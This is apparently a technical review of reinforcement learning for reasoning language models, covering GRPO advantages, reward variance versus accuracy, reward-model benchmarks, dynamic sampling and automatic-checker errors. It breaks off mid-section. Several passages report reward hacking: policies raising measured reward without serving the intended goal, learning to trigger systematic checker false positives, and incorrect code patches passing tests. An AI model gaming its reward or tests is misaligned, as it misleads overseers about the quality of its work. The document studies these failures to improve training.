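# Reward quality, strategy diversity and tool use in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

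## How language models are trained to reason with rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does, without giving it example answers to copy. Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large corpus, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Late in training, they give it problems, let it write its own attempts, score each attempt, and adjust the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Since early 2025, this has been the usual way to build reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long stretch of working before giving an answer.

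Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution over the responses it could give to a prompt. The *base model* is the same model before reinforcement learning. A *rollout* is one complete sampled attempt, including the working, the final answer and, in some systems, calls to tools such as a code interpreter. The *reward* is the score the rollout receives.

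For example, the policy might be given a competition problem whose answer is 204. It writes eight rollouts, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities, so some rollouts differ only in wording and others in method. A short program checks each final answer and returns a reward of 1 for 204 and 0 for anything else. If two rollouts are correct, the training software slightly changes the model's weights to make those two more probable and the other six less probable. The process repeats with new problems for hundreds or thousands of steps.

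This loop trains the policy on its own output and does not use expert solutions, even when they exist, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) makes explicit. Generating that output takes most of the compute. For the 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025), a fully documented open release from the Allen Institute for AI, rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The developers used 20 server nodes to generate rollouts and 8 to compute updates, and the updating nodes still spent 75% of their time waiting for data.

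### Where the score comes from

The same loop was used before reasoning models, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, developers train a second model to predict which response people would prefer, and the score from that *reward model* becomes the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer instead. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier training recipe from the same institute. It kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gave a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write both methods in one mathematical form and conclude that they differ mainly in what the reward means, and much less in the algorithm.

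A reward model estimates human preference from examples, and it can become less reliable as the policy changes and produces text less like those examples. An answer check does not have this weakness, but it only works on problems with checkable answers, which excludes most of what people ask of a language model.

In practice the reward for reasoning comes from one of four scorers, or from a mixture of them:

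- An exact check compares the final answer with a reference, or runs the submitted code against test cases.
- A process reward model scores each step of a solution and not only its end.
- A preference model, the kind that RLHF uses, returns a number for how well people would like the response.
- A model judge reads the response against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and grades it.

A single training run can combine several kinds of reward. For *Olmo 3*, the developers checked mathematics with a computer-algebra package, code with test cases, and instruction-following with functions that test each constraint in the prompt. Ordinary chat has no such check, so they had another language model grade responses from 0 to 1, sometimes against a reference answer. Exact checks can also be wrong, since automated verifiers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones, as Cai, Wang and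 colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

### From a group of scores to an update

A raw score of 1 is hard to interpret alone. On an easy problem a success is unremarkable, while on a hard one it is the most useful thing in the batch. The update therefore needs a baseline, some estimate of how well the policy does on this problem on average. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, gets its baseline from a critic, an additional model that predicts the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. It treats the rollouts for one problem as a group and measures each against the group's mean:

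$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards across all $G$ rollouts in the group, and $A_i$ is the *advantage*, which determines whether training makes the rollout more or less likely, and how strongly.

In the example above, two of eight rollouts are correct, so the mean is 0.25. For right-or-wrong rewards with a share $m$ correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives, and here that comes to $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight numbers sum to zero. (This is the population standard deviation, which *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026)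 writes out in full. Software that divides by seven instead of eight would give +1.62 and −0.54.)

The same arithmetic for other groups of eight:

| Correct rollouts | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

The update greatly raises the probability of a rare success and greatly lowers that of a rare failure. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if a solution has nine sound steps and an error in the tenth that makes the answer wrong, the update lowers the probability of all ten.

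The top and bottom rows of the table show groups in which every rollout fails or every rollout succeeds. In both cases, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal for updating the policy, however much computation was used to generate it. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the software has to guard against dividing by zero or discard the group.) *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) had to avoid this problem when training a model to get out of a room in a simulated game. Every attempt would have succeeded with the usual limit of 20 moves, so the paper reduced the limit to between 4 and 7.

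GRPO does not simply maximize the advantage-weighted probability of the rollouts. Its full objective has two restraints:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. It starts at 1 and moves away from 1 when trainers make several updates from one batch. Clipping limits how much this change can increase the objective. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, making a correct rollout more likely stops increasing the objective once the rollout is 1.2 times as likely as when it was sampled.

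The other restraint is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the current policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the model from which training started, and is zero when the two are identical. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. When all rewards in a group are equal, the penalty is the one term left in the objective, and it can only pull the policy back towards the reference.

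Apart from the restraints, the goal is to maximize expected reward. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, as *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) explains. The number of different ways the policy can succeed is not part of this goal.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the recipes that followed

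The loop was a specialist technique until January 2025, but became the common one after the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a base model, skipping the usual stage in which a model first imitates worked solutions. The reward gave equal weight to whether the answer was correct and whether the response kept its working inside the required tags.

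Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps. The KL penalty constrained the policy only loosely, because $\beta$ was 0.001 and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses also grew longer during training and contained more checking and backtracking, though DeepSeek did not directly reward length or these behaviours.

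DeepSeek did not use trained reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its measured reward without serving the intended goal. The finished DeepSeek-R1 also had to be pleasant to use, so DeepSeek added preference-based rewards, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage.

Other groups quickly copied DeepSeek-R1's training method. Among the open replications that *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tabulates, Skywork-OR1, Mini-R1 and DeepScaleR all pair GRPO with rewards for accuracy and format. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that gains from RLVR should count as provisional until evaluators give both models being compared the same number of attempts and screen for test problems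 in the training data.

Later recipes have mostly kept the group baseline and altered what surrounds it. The *Olmo 3* developers made several changes, drawing on work published during 2025:

- They dropped groups with equal rewards and sampled new ones to keep the batch full.
- They stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation. Division enlarges the advantages in lopsided groups, by a factor of about three when one rollout in eight is correct, so it tilts training towards problems that are nearly always failed or nearly always solved.
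- They averaged the loss over all tokens in the batch, because averaging within each response first introduces a bias related to length.
- They set the upper clipping limit slightly higher than the lower one, which leaves room for larger increases in a token's probability.
- They removed the KL penalty.

Practice varies most on the KL penalty. The same institute's previous generation, in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), used GRPO with $\beta$ = 0.1 for its 32-billion-parameter model, a hundred times DeepSeek's value. Olmo 3's developers removed the penalty to allow freer updates, and they report that training stayed stable without it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped the penalty because the second copy of the model it requires would not fit in the memory of two graphics processors. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement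 Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), which takes its reward from a rubric, keeps the penalty at 0.1. These choices do not show whether the penalty helps, since the models, rewards and budgets also differ.

DeepSeek has changed how it scores responses more than it has changed the update rule. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it still trained a specialist model for each domain with GRPO, using settings close to its earlier ones. For tasks without a simple check, it replaced reward models that output only a preference score with the policy network itself, which judges responses using rubrics. It then merged more than ten specialists into one model through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own responses and learns to match its teachers' token probabilities on them.

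DeepSeek introduced no new training algorithm with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). It credits essentially all of the improvement from this phase of training to sets of tasks that are larger, more varied and easier to check. This is a developer's account of its own pipeline, and outsiders can't easily test it. Still, it suggests that most of the difficulty now lies in the tasks and scores rather than the update rule, at least for a laboratory with DeepSeek's resources.

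### Strategies, entropy and repeated attempts

Accuracy on a single attempt can rise while the policy's range of methods shrinks, and describing that takes three more terms.

A *strategy* is a high-level method of solving a problem, as distinct from the wording of a particular solution. For example, listing cases and setting up a recurrence are two strategies for counting the ways to tile a strip of floor. Two write-ups of the recurrence with different variable names use the same strategy.

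*Entropy* measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are, usually at each token. If the possible next tokens have probabilities $q_1, q_2, \dots$, the entropy is $-\sum_j q_j \log_2 q_j$ bits. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, and a 99 to 1 split gives about 0.08. Entropy is popular as a measure of variety because it is easy to compute during training, but it measures variety in strategies imperfectly. A policy that always uses the recurrence can have high entropy if it words the solution in many different ways. The choice between the recurrence and cases may depend on one early token, and that choice adds at most one bit to the total entropy of a response thousands of tokens long.

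The usual way to find out what a policy can still do is to let it try many times. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 0.05 and $k$ = 64, the formula gives about 0.96, so a policy that fails 95% of the time is still very likely to succeed at least once in 64 attempts. The formula also matters for training. For the same problem, pass@8 is only 0.34, so about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and under GRPO these groups give the policy no learning signal.

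Two policies with the same average score on single attempts can have very different pass@64. A policy that solves every problem half the time scores 50% on single attempts, and its pass@64 is practically 1. A policy that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest also scores 50%, but its pass@64 is only 0.5. The training objective has the same value for both policies, but someone who can make 64 attempts at each problem and recognize a correct answer would much prefer the first.

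The second policy is an extreme example of *diversity collapse*, the concentration of a trained policy on few strategies, which researchers worry about. This can happen even when the scorer makes no mistakes. Scoring errors cause a separate problem, because the update amplifies whatever earned the reward, deserved or not. Researchers therefore need to study both what a policy learns from incorrect scores and what it loses during long training on correct ones.

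## What makes a reward signal a good teacher

A scorer can rank every pair of responses correctly and still teach the policy very slowly. The usual measure of a reward model is its *accuracy*, the share of response pairs that it puts in the right order. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores, but the policy update depends on that gap. *Reward variance* measures how far apart the scores lie for the responses that the policy actually writes:

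$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(y) - \bar r)^2\big]$$

Here $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. A response that the policy almost never generates adds almost nothing to the variance, even if its reward is extreme.

A good reward signal also has to stay accurate as the policy changes. Developers usually don't test this, because they measure accuracy on a fixed set of responses, often from other models. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small judge whose agreement with reference labels on science answers was 0.835 in macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to criteria an answer meets and criteria it fails. On responses from two other model families, the same judge scored 0.741.

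### Why a small spread slows training

Suppose a policy gives one of three answers to a problem: a correct one with probability 0.1, a poor one with probability 0.45, and a worse one with probability 0.45. A narrow scorer gives them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. It ranks them perfectly, but the variance of its scores is only 0.00004. A wide scorer gives them 1.0, 0.0 and 0.1. It ranks two of the three pairs correctly, because it puts the worse answer above the poor one, but the variance of its scores is 0.083, nearly 2,000 times as large.

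In the simplest model of a policy, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and raising an answer's logit makes that answer more likely relative to the others. Training changes each logit at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage, $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)$:

| Answer | Probability | Change in logit, narrow scorer | Change in logit, wide scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
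| Correct | 0.10 | +0.0014 | +0.0855 |
| Poor | 0.45 | +0.0016 | −0.0653 |
| Worse | 0.45 | −0.0029 | −0.0203 |

The wide scorer raises the correct answer's logit about 63 times as fast as the narrow scorer does. The narrow scorer raises the poor answer's logit slightly faster than the correct one's, because the poor answer scores above average and the policy samples it 4.5 times as often. The wide scorer's ranking mistake does little harm. The worse answer gains a little probability at first, because its logit falls more slowly than the poor answer's, but loses it as the correct answer becomes dominant.

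Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general result of this kind. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a fixed amount $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma \;\geq\; c \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start of training, the average runs over the training prompts, and $c$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network. The bound applies to the reward that the trainer uses and also to true quality. As the variance approaches zero, the minimum time grows without limit, however accurate the ranking.

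The proof starts from the fact that the gradient of the objective shrinks with the variance. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training began, so Razin and colleagues also showed that the higher derivatives shrink. They call the result a flat landscape, meaning that small changes to the weights in any direction hardly change the expected reward. The cube root in the bound reduces the effect of variance, so the minimum time differs by a factor of about 12.5 between the narrow and wide scorers. The bound is only a lower limit on training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

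Two further theorems cover a simplified policy with a separate logit for every response. One shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast if that model gives a much higher score to one good response. The other shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy. A model that singles out one excellent response helps a policy that sometimes writes it, but is nearly useless for a policy that never does. These are existence proofs built on extreme cases, so they don't establish how often real reward models behave this way.

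None of this applies to *best-of-N sampling*, in which a system generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters there, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which removes most of the difference in advantage size between the two scorers. The correct answer's advantage, averaged over many rollouts, becomes about +2.1 with the narrow scorer and +3.0 with the wide one. The bound from Razin and colleagues is for the plain objective, which does not include this division.

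But division enlarges mistakes along with real differences, because it rescales an update without changing which rollouts the update favours. In the example, 43% of groups of eight contain no correct answer ($0.9^8 \approx 0.43$). If such a group has four poor answers and four worse ones, the wide scorer gives the worse answers an advantage of +0.05 without division, which is tiny compared with the +0.855 that a correct answer gets on average. With division they get +1, so a ranking error that had little effect now causes a full-sized update in the wrong direction.

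If the narrow scorer's scores vary by 0.01 for reasons unrelated to quality, the order within a group is close to random, and division turns that randomness into large updates. For a similar reason, Razin and colleagues doubt that multiplying all rewards by a constant can fix low variance. When the true gradient is nearly zero, an estimate from a few samples may be mostly noise, and multiplication amplifies the noise too. In their preliminary tests, rescaling did not change the trends. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes a more refined method, which adjusts the rewards within a group so that their variance provably rises while the expected reward stays the same.

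### Experiments on spread and accuracy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed reward models that differed in both properties. Their policy was a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used a strong public reward model as the true reward, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores while keeping their ranking. They then put all six on a common scale and trained the policy with each. The training algorithm, RLOO, compares each rollout with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation.

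The compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. It had an accuracy of 100% and a variance of 0.111, while the other five ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly and had variances from 0.314 to 0.630. After one pass through the data, gains in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Their correlation with the average of accuracy and variance was 0.94.

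Those correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and flat, so accuracy's negative correlation partly reflects that choice. Razin and colleagues note that the sign can change with the set of models. Surprisingly, training with a learned reward model could work better than training with the true reward for the first couple of passes. With longer training, this advantage disappeared, and the true reward could begin to fall because of reward hacking.

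In tests of four public reward models on several Pythia and Llama policies, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. High variance speeds up learning of whatever a reward model measures, including its errors. The reward model with the highest variance for every policy raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the largest rise in true reward.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) showed that variance at the start of training is not enough to predict speed either. In one simulation, the best answer earned 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy began with a much higher probability of giving the mediocre answer. Training on these correct rewards made the policy concentrate on the mediocre answer and stall. When the researchers wrongly scored that answer −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.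 Starting variance was higher with the correct rewards, but it collapsed once the policy settled on the mediocre answer. The narrow scorer's push towards the poor answer is a smaller example of the same effect.

If the best answer has initial probability $p_\star$, the proof shows that learning takes time of at least order $p_\star^{-14/13}$ with correct rewards and at most order $p_\star^{-1}$ with the error. The absolute gap can be arbitrarily large, but the guaranteed ratio grows only as the thirteenth root of $1/p_\star$, so the proof alone does not establish that correct rewards cause a large relative delay.

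The same paper also tests a more practical question, whether partly correct responses should earn partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two constraints. The partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the all-or-nothing reward gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy could end up learning only that one with partial credit, while all-or-nothing rewards let it learn both. In other cases partial credit worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed, so neither design is generally better.

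Xie and colleagues provide the clearest recent evidence that a judge's accuracy can differ from how well it teaches. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO five times, changing only the judge. Four judges were probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, and the fifth wrote out its verdicts. GPT-4o graded the finished policies. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

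| Judge | Agreement on fixed responses | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The judge with the best agreement trained the worst policy, and the judge with the lowest agreement trained the second-best. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave more scores near the ends of the scale, leaving less variation within each group. If so, GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation did not fix the problem. The evidence covers one policy and one set of science rubrics. The 1.7B judge used in training was also fitted separately, so the two columns do not describe exactly the same judge.

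### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Most benchmarks for reward models measure accuracy on a fixed set of responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, and all were checked for overlap with twenty common evaluations. The prompts cover six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. In five of these, a reward model has to give its highest score to the one good response among four, so random guessing would score 25%.

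Malik and colleagues built the answer keys differently for each domain. Programs check whether a response follows a precise instruction, such as avoiding a given letter. For factuality, two language models had to give the same label, and people checked every mathematics item. The ties domain comes closest to measuring spread. It uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and gives a model credit when the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among its scores for right answers.

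They then tested whether benchmark scores predict results in best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. For best-of-N, they had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each question on seven evaluations, and benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. For reinforcement learning, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 policy by PPO with each of 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies.

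Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse results when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own base model. This fits the finding of Razin and colleagues that the best reward model depends on the policy.

Other studies also found that accuracy is a poor guide to training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that top models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training. Shang and colleagues trained four policies with 13 reward models each and tested a modified accuracy measure. It does not count a ranking mistake when the wrongly preferred response still scores below the policy's current average, since training will generally not favour that response. (It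 would not count the wide scorer's mistake, because the worse answer gets 0.1 and the average is 0.145.) The change usually helped, but correlations with training gains stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 examples predicted gains much less well than accuracy on the training prompts.

Newer benchmarks tend to be more specialized. Scores on *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogue, have a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The difference is small, and the comparison does not involve reinforcement learning. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences. It covers both best-of-N and PPO, and it reports a higher correlation with policy quality than other benchmarks achieve.

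Two other projects measure something besides ranking. *R-Align* (2026) studied judges that explain their verdicts. Verdict accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with results after RLHF, while a score that also assessed the explanations reached 0.95. However, the verdict accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow makes a weak correlation likely. *Reward Auditor* (2025) measures how much a reward model degrades under perturbed conditions. Its risk score has a rank correlation of −0.88 with policy performance under those conditions. In all four cases, the people who proposed the measure also ran the comparison, so these figures need independent replication.

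### Dynamic sampling and its cost

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its variance on a prompt is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate. The variance peaks at $p = 0.5$ and is zero when the policy always fails or always succeeds. *MMR1* (2025) complements the bound on slow learning by showing that, for a basic policy-gradient algorithm, the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance. This gives trainers a reason to choose prompts by variance. They can drop prompts with a very high or very low pass rate, or sample prompts in proportion to their variance, and *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes both methods.

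*Dynamic sampling*, used in training Olmo 3, selects groups after generation by replacing those whose responses all receive the same reward. Without it, the number of useful groups in a batch shrinks as the policy learns to solve more of the problems on every attempt.

The main cost is the extra generation. If attempts are independent, the cost for groups of eight depends on the success rate as follows:

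| Success rate on the problem | Groups with mixed rewards | Rollouts generated per usable group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | 10 |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 24 |
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 104 |

Filtering by estimated pass rate avoids some of this waste, but the estimates go out of date as the policy improves. Dynamic sampling also shifts training towards problems of middling difficulty. It can't help with a problem that the policy never solves. It drops problems that the policy always solves too, and if the trainer uses a KL penalty, this removes the KL terms that would have pulled the policy towards the reference model on those problems.

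The equality test works poorly for graded rewards. A group containing the narrow scorer's 0.51 and 0.50 passes the filter because the numbers differ, even though it carries almost no information. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* notes that the pass-rate and variance methods it describes assume right-or-wrong rewards, and it looks for variation in continuous rubric scores instead. With right-or-wrong rewards, the filter depends on the checker's accuracy. On a problem the policy never solves, a checker that wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers will make about 8% of groups look mixed, and dynamic sampling will keep exactly those groups.

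## Errors in automatic answer checking

An automatic checker can reject a correct response, which is a *false negative*, or accept a wrong one, which is a *false positive*. The harm from a mistake depends more on whether the policy can learn to trigger it than on how often it happens.

### How checkers decide, and how often they are wrong

A rule-based checker for mathematics extracts the final answer from the response, rewrites it in a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. The simplest checkers compare strings. Others allow a small numerical difference or use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. These checkers fail on answer forms that their programmers did not foresee. A checker may reject "3 hours" when the reference is "180 minutes", or 1/e² − 1/6 when the reference is the equal expression (6 − e²)/(6e²).

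A model-based checker is a language model that compares the response with a reference answer and gives a verdict. Generative checkers write out their reasoning first, while discriminative ones output only the verdict. Both can handle unusual notation, but irrelevant text in a response can change their verdicts. For code, a checker that runs tests accepts any program that fails only on inputs the tests omit.

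In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested checkers on responses to problems from four mathematics training sets. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct after confirming that these agreed closely with human verdicts. Three widely used rule-based checkers had a *precision* above 99%, so almost every answer they accepted was correct. Their *recall*, the share of correct answers that they accepted, averaged 86%. It fell to 78% on one of the harder sets and below 60% on general-science questions. Recall was also lower on responses from stronger models, which solve more of the problems whose answers are hard to compare.

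These false negatives made training less effective. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a hybrid checker, which runs a small language model only when the rules reject an answer. The policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with rules alone, and further training did not close the gap.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, collected newer measurements in a survey of 58 studies. Three of them show how differently checkers can err:

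| Checker | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, on the MATH-500 benchmark | 10.4% | none |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B reward model, on deliberately corrupted wrong answers | 39.2% | 2.0% |

Small choices in a rule-based checker can greatly change how many correct answers it accepts. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers, and one accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. For 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests.

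Nearly all of these rates, like reward-model accuracy, were measured on fixed sets of responses, so they can go out of date. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% from strong ones.

### What random errors do to the update

Suppose a checker accepts a correct response with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, and nothing else about the response affects these chances. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the checker accepts a share

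$$q = tp + f(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p$$

of its rollouts. In a large group, GRPO subtracts $q$ from each reward and divides by $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. A correct rollout has an expected reward of $t$ and a wrong one has $f$, so the expected gap between their advantages is

$$\frac{t-f}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

With $p$ = 0.5, $t$ = 0.9 and $f$ = 0.1, $q$ is 0.5 and the gap is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Without errors it would be 2.0. The policy still learns in the right direction, but the signal is a fifth weaker. The loss depends on the difficulty of the problem, even when $t - f$ stays at 0.8:

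| Checker | Gap at $p$ = 0.05 | Gap at $p$ = 0.5 | Gap at $p$ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 4.59 | 2.00 | 4.59 |
| Both errors ($t$ = 0.9, $f$ = 0.1) | 2.31 | 1.60 | 2.31 |
| False negatives only ($t$ = 0.8, $f$ = 0) | 4.08 | 1.63 | 1.87 |
| False positives only ($t$ = 1, $f$ = 0.2) | 1.87 | 1.63 | 4.08 |

False positives do the most damage on hard problems. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time and the checker accepts a fifth of wrong answers, about four in five accepted rollouts are wrong. False negatives do the most damage on easy problems, where most rejected rollouts are correct.

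The difference $t - f$ is called Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO as a competition between correct and wrong responses. In this model, wrong responses disappear if the index is positive and replace correct ones if it is negative. If the index is zero, training has no consistent direction. As long as the index is positive, random checking errors therefore mainly affect how long learning takes.

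Real training stops after a limited time, though, so slower learning can mean a worse final policy. Gupta and Joshi report that in the code experiments from *Rate or Fate?*, the policy scored 20.8 with an exact checker. With an index of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. That order fits the table, since the policy failed most of the problems.

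Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, provide the best-known evidence that noise is tolerable. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on short Python problems with three tests each. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they decided at random, with a chosen probability, whether to reverse every test result for the whole group of rollouts. Without noise, the average score late in training was 0.890. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that at every noise rate they tested up to 20%, was about 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%.

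The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Later papers often cite this work for the claim that training tolerates 15% noise, but according to its current version, the results do not establish a general threshold.

Reversing a whole group is also a mild form of noise. It turns every advantage $A$ into $-A$, so the average advantage is $(1-2\varepsilon)A$ when the reversal probability is $\varepsilon$. At 20% noise, on average, each rollout keeps 60% of its usual advantage and the order of the rollouts stays the same. When Plesner and colleagues reversed results for individual rollouts at a rate of 10%, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.883 for whole groups. They also added no noise to the part of the reward that penalizes responses without a code block.

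In their last experiment, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its best score was 0.704, and the score then fell while the reward from the judge kept rising. They did only one run with each judge. Unlike random reversals, a judge's mistakes depend on what the response contains, and Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments do not model such persistent errors.

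### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

An error is *systematic* if it depends on some property of the response, so that similar responses get the same wrong score every time. If a group of eight rollouts has three that are correct, two that are wrong but that the checker accepts, and three that are wrong and that it rejects, the mean reward is 5/8 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The five accepted rollouts, including the two wrong ones, each get an advantage of +0.77, and the three rejected ones each get −1.29. With an exact checker, the correct rollouts would each have gotten +1.29 and all five wrong ones −0.77.

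If the two mistakes were random, the checker would usually reject similar responses in later groups, and those responses would become less likely again. If the mistakes are systematic, the checker rewards similar responses in every later group, and those responses become more common each time.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could compute every true score. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with an exact checker, and each model's accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then added specific errors to the checker.

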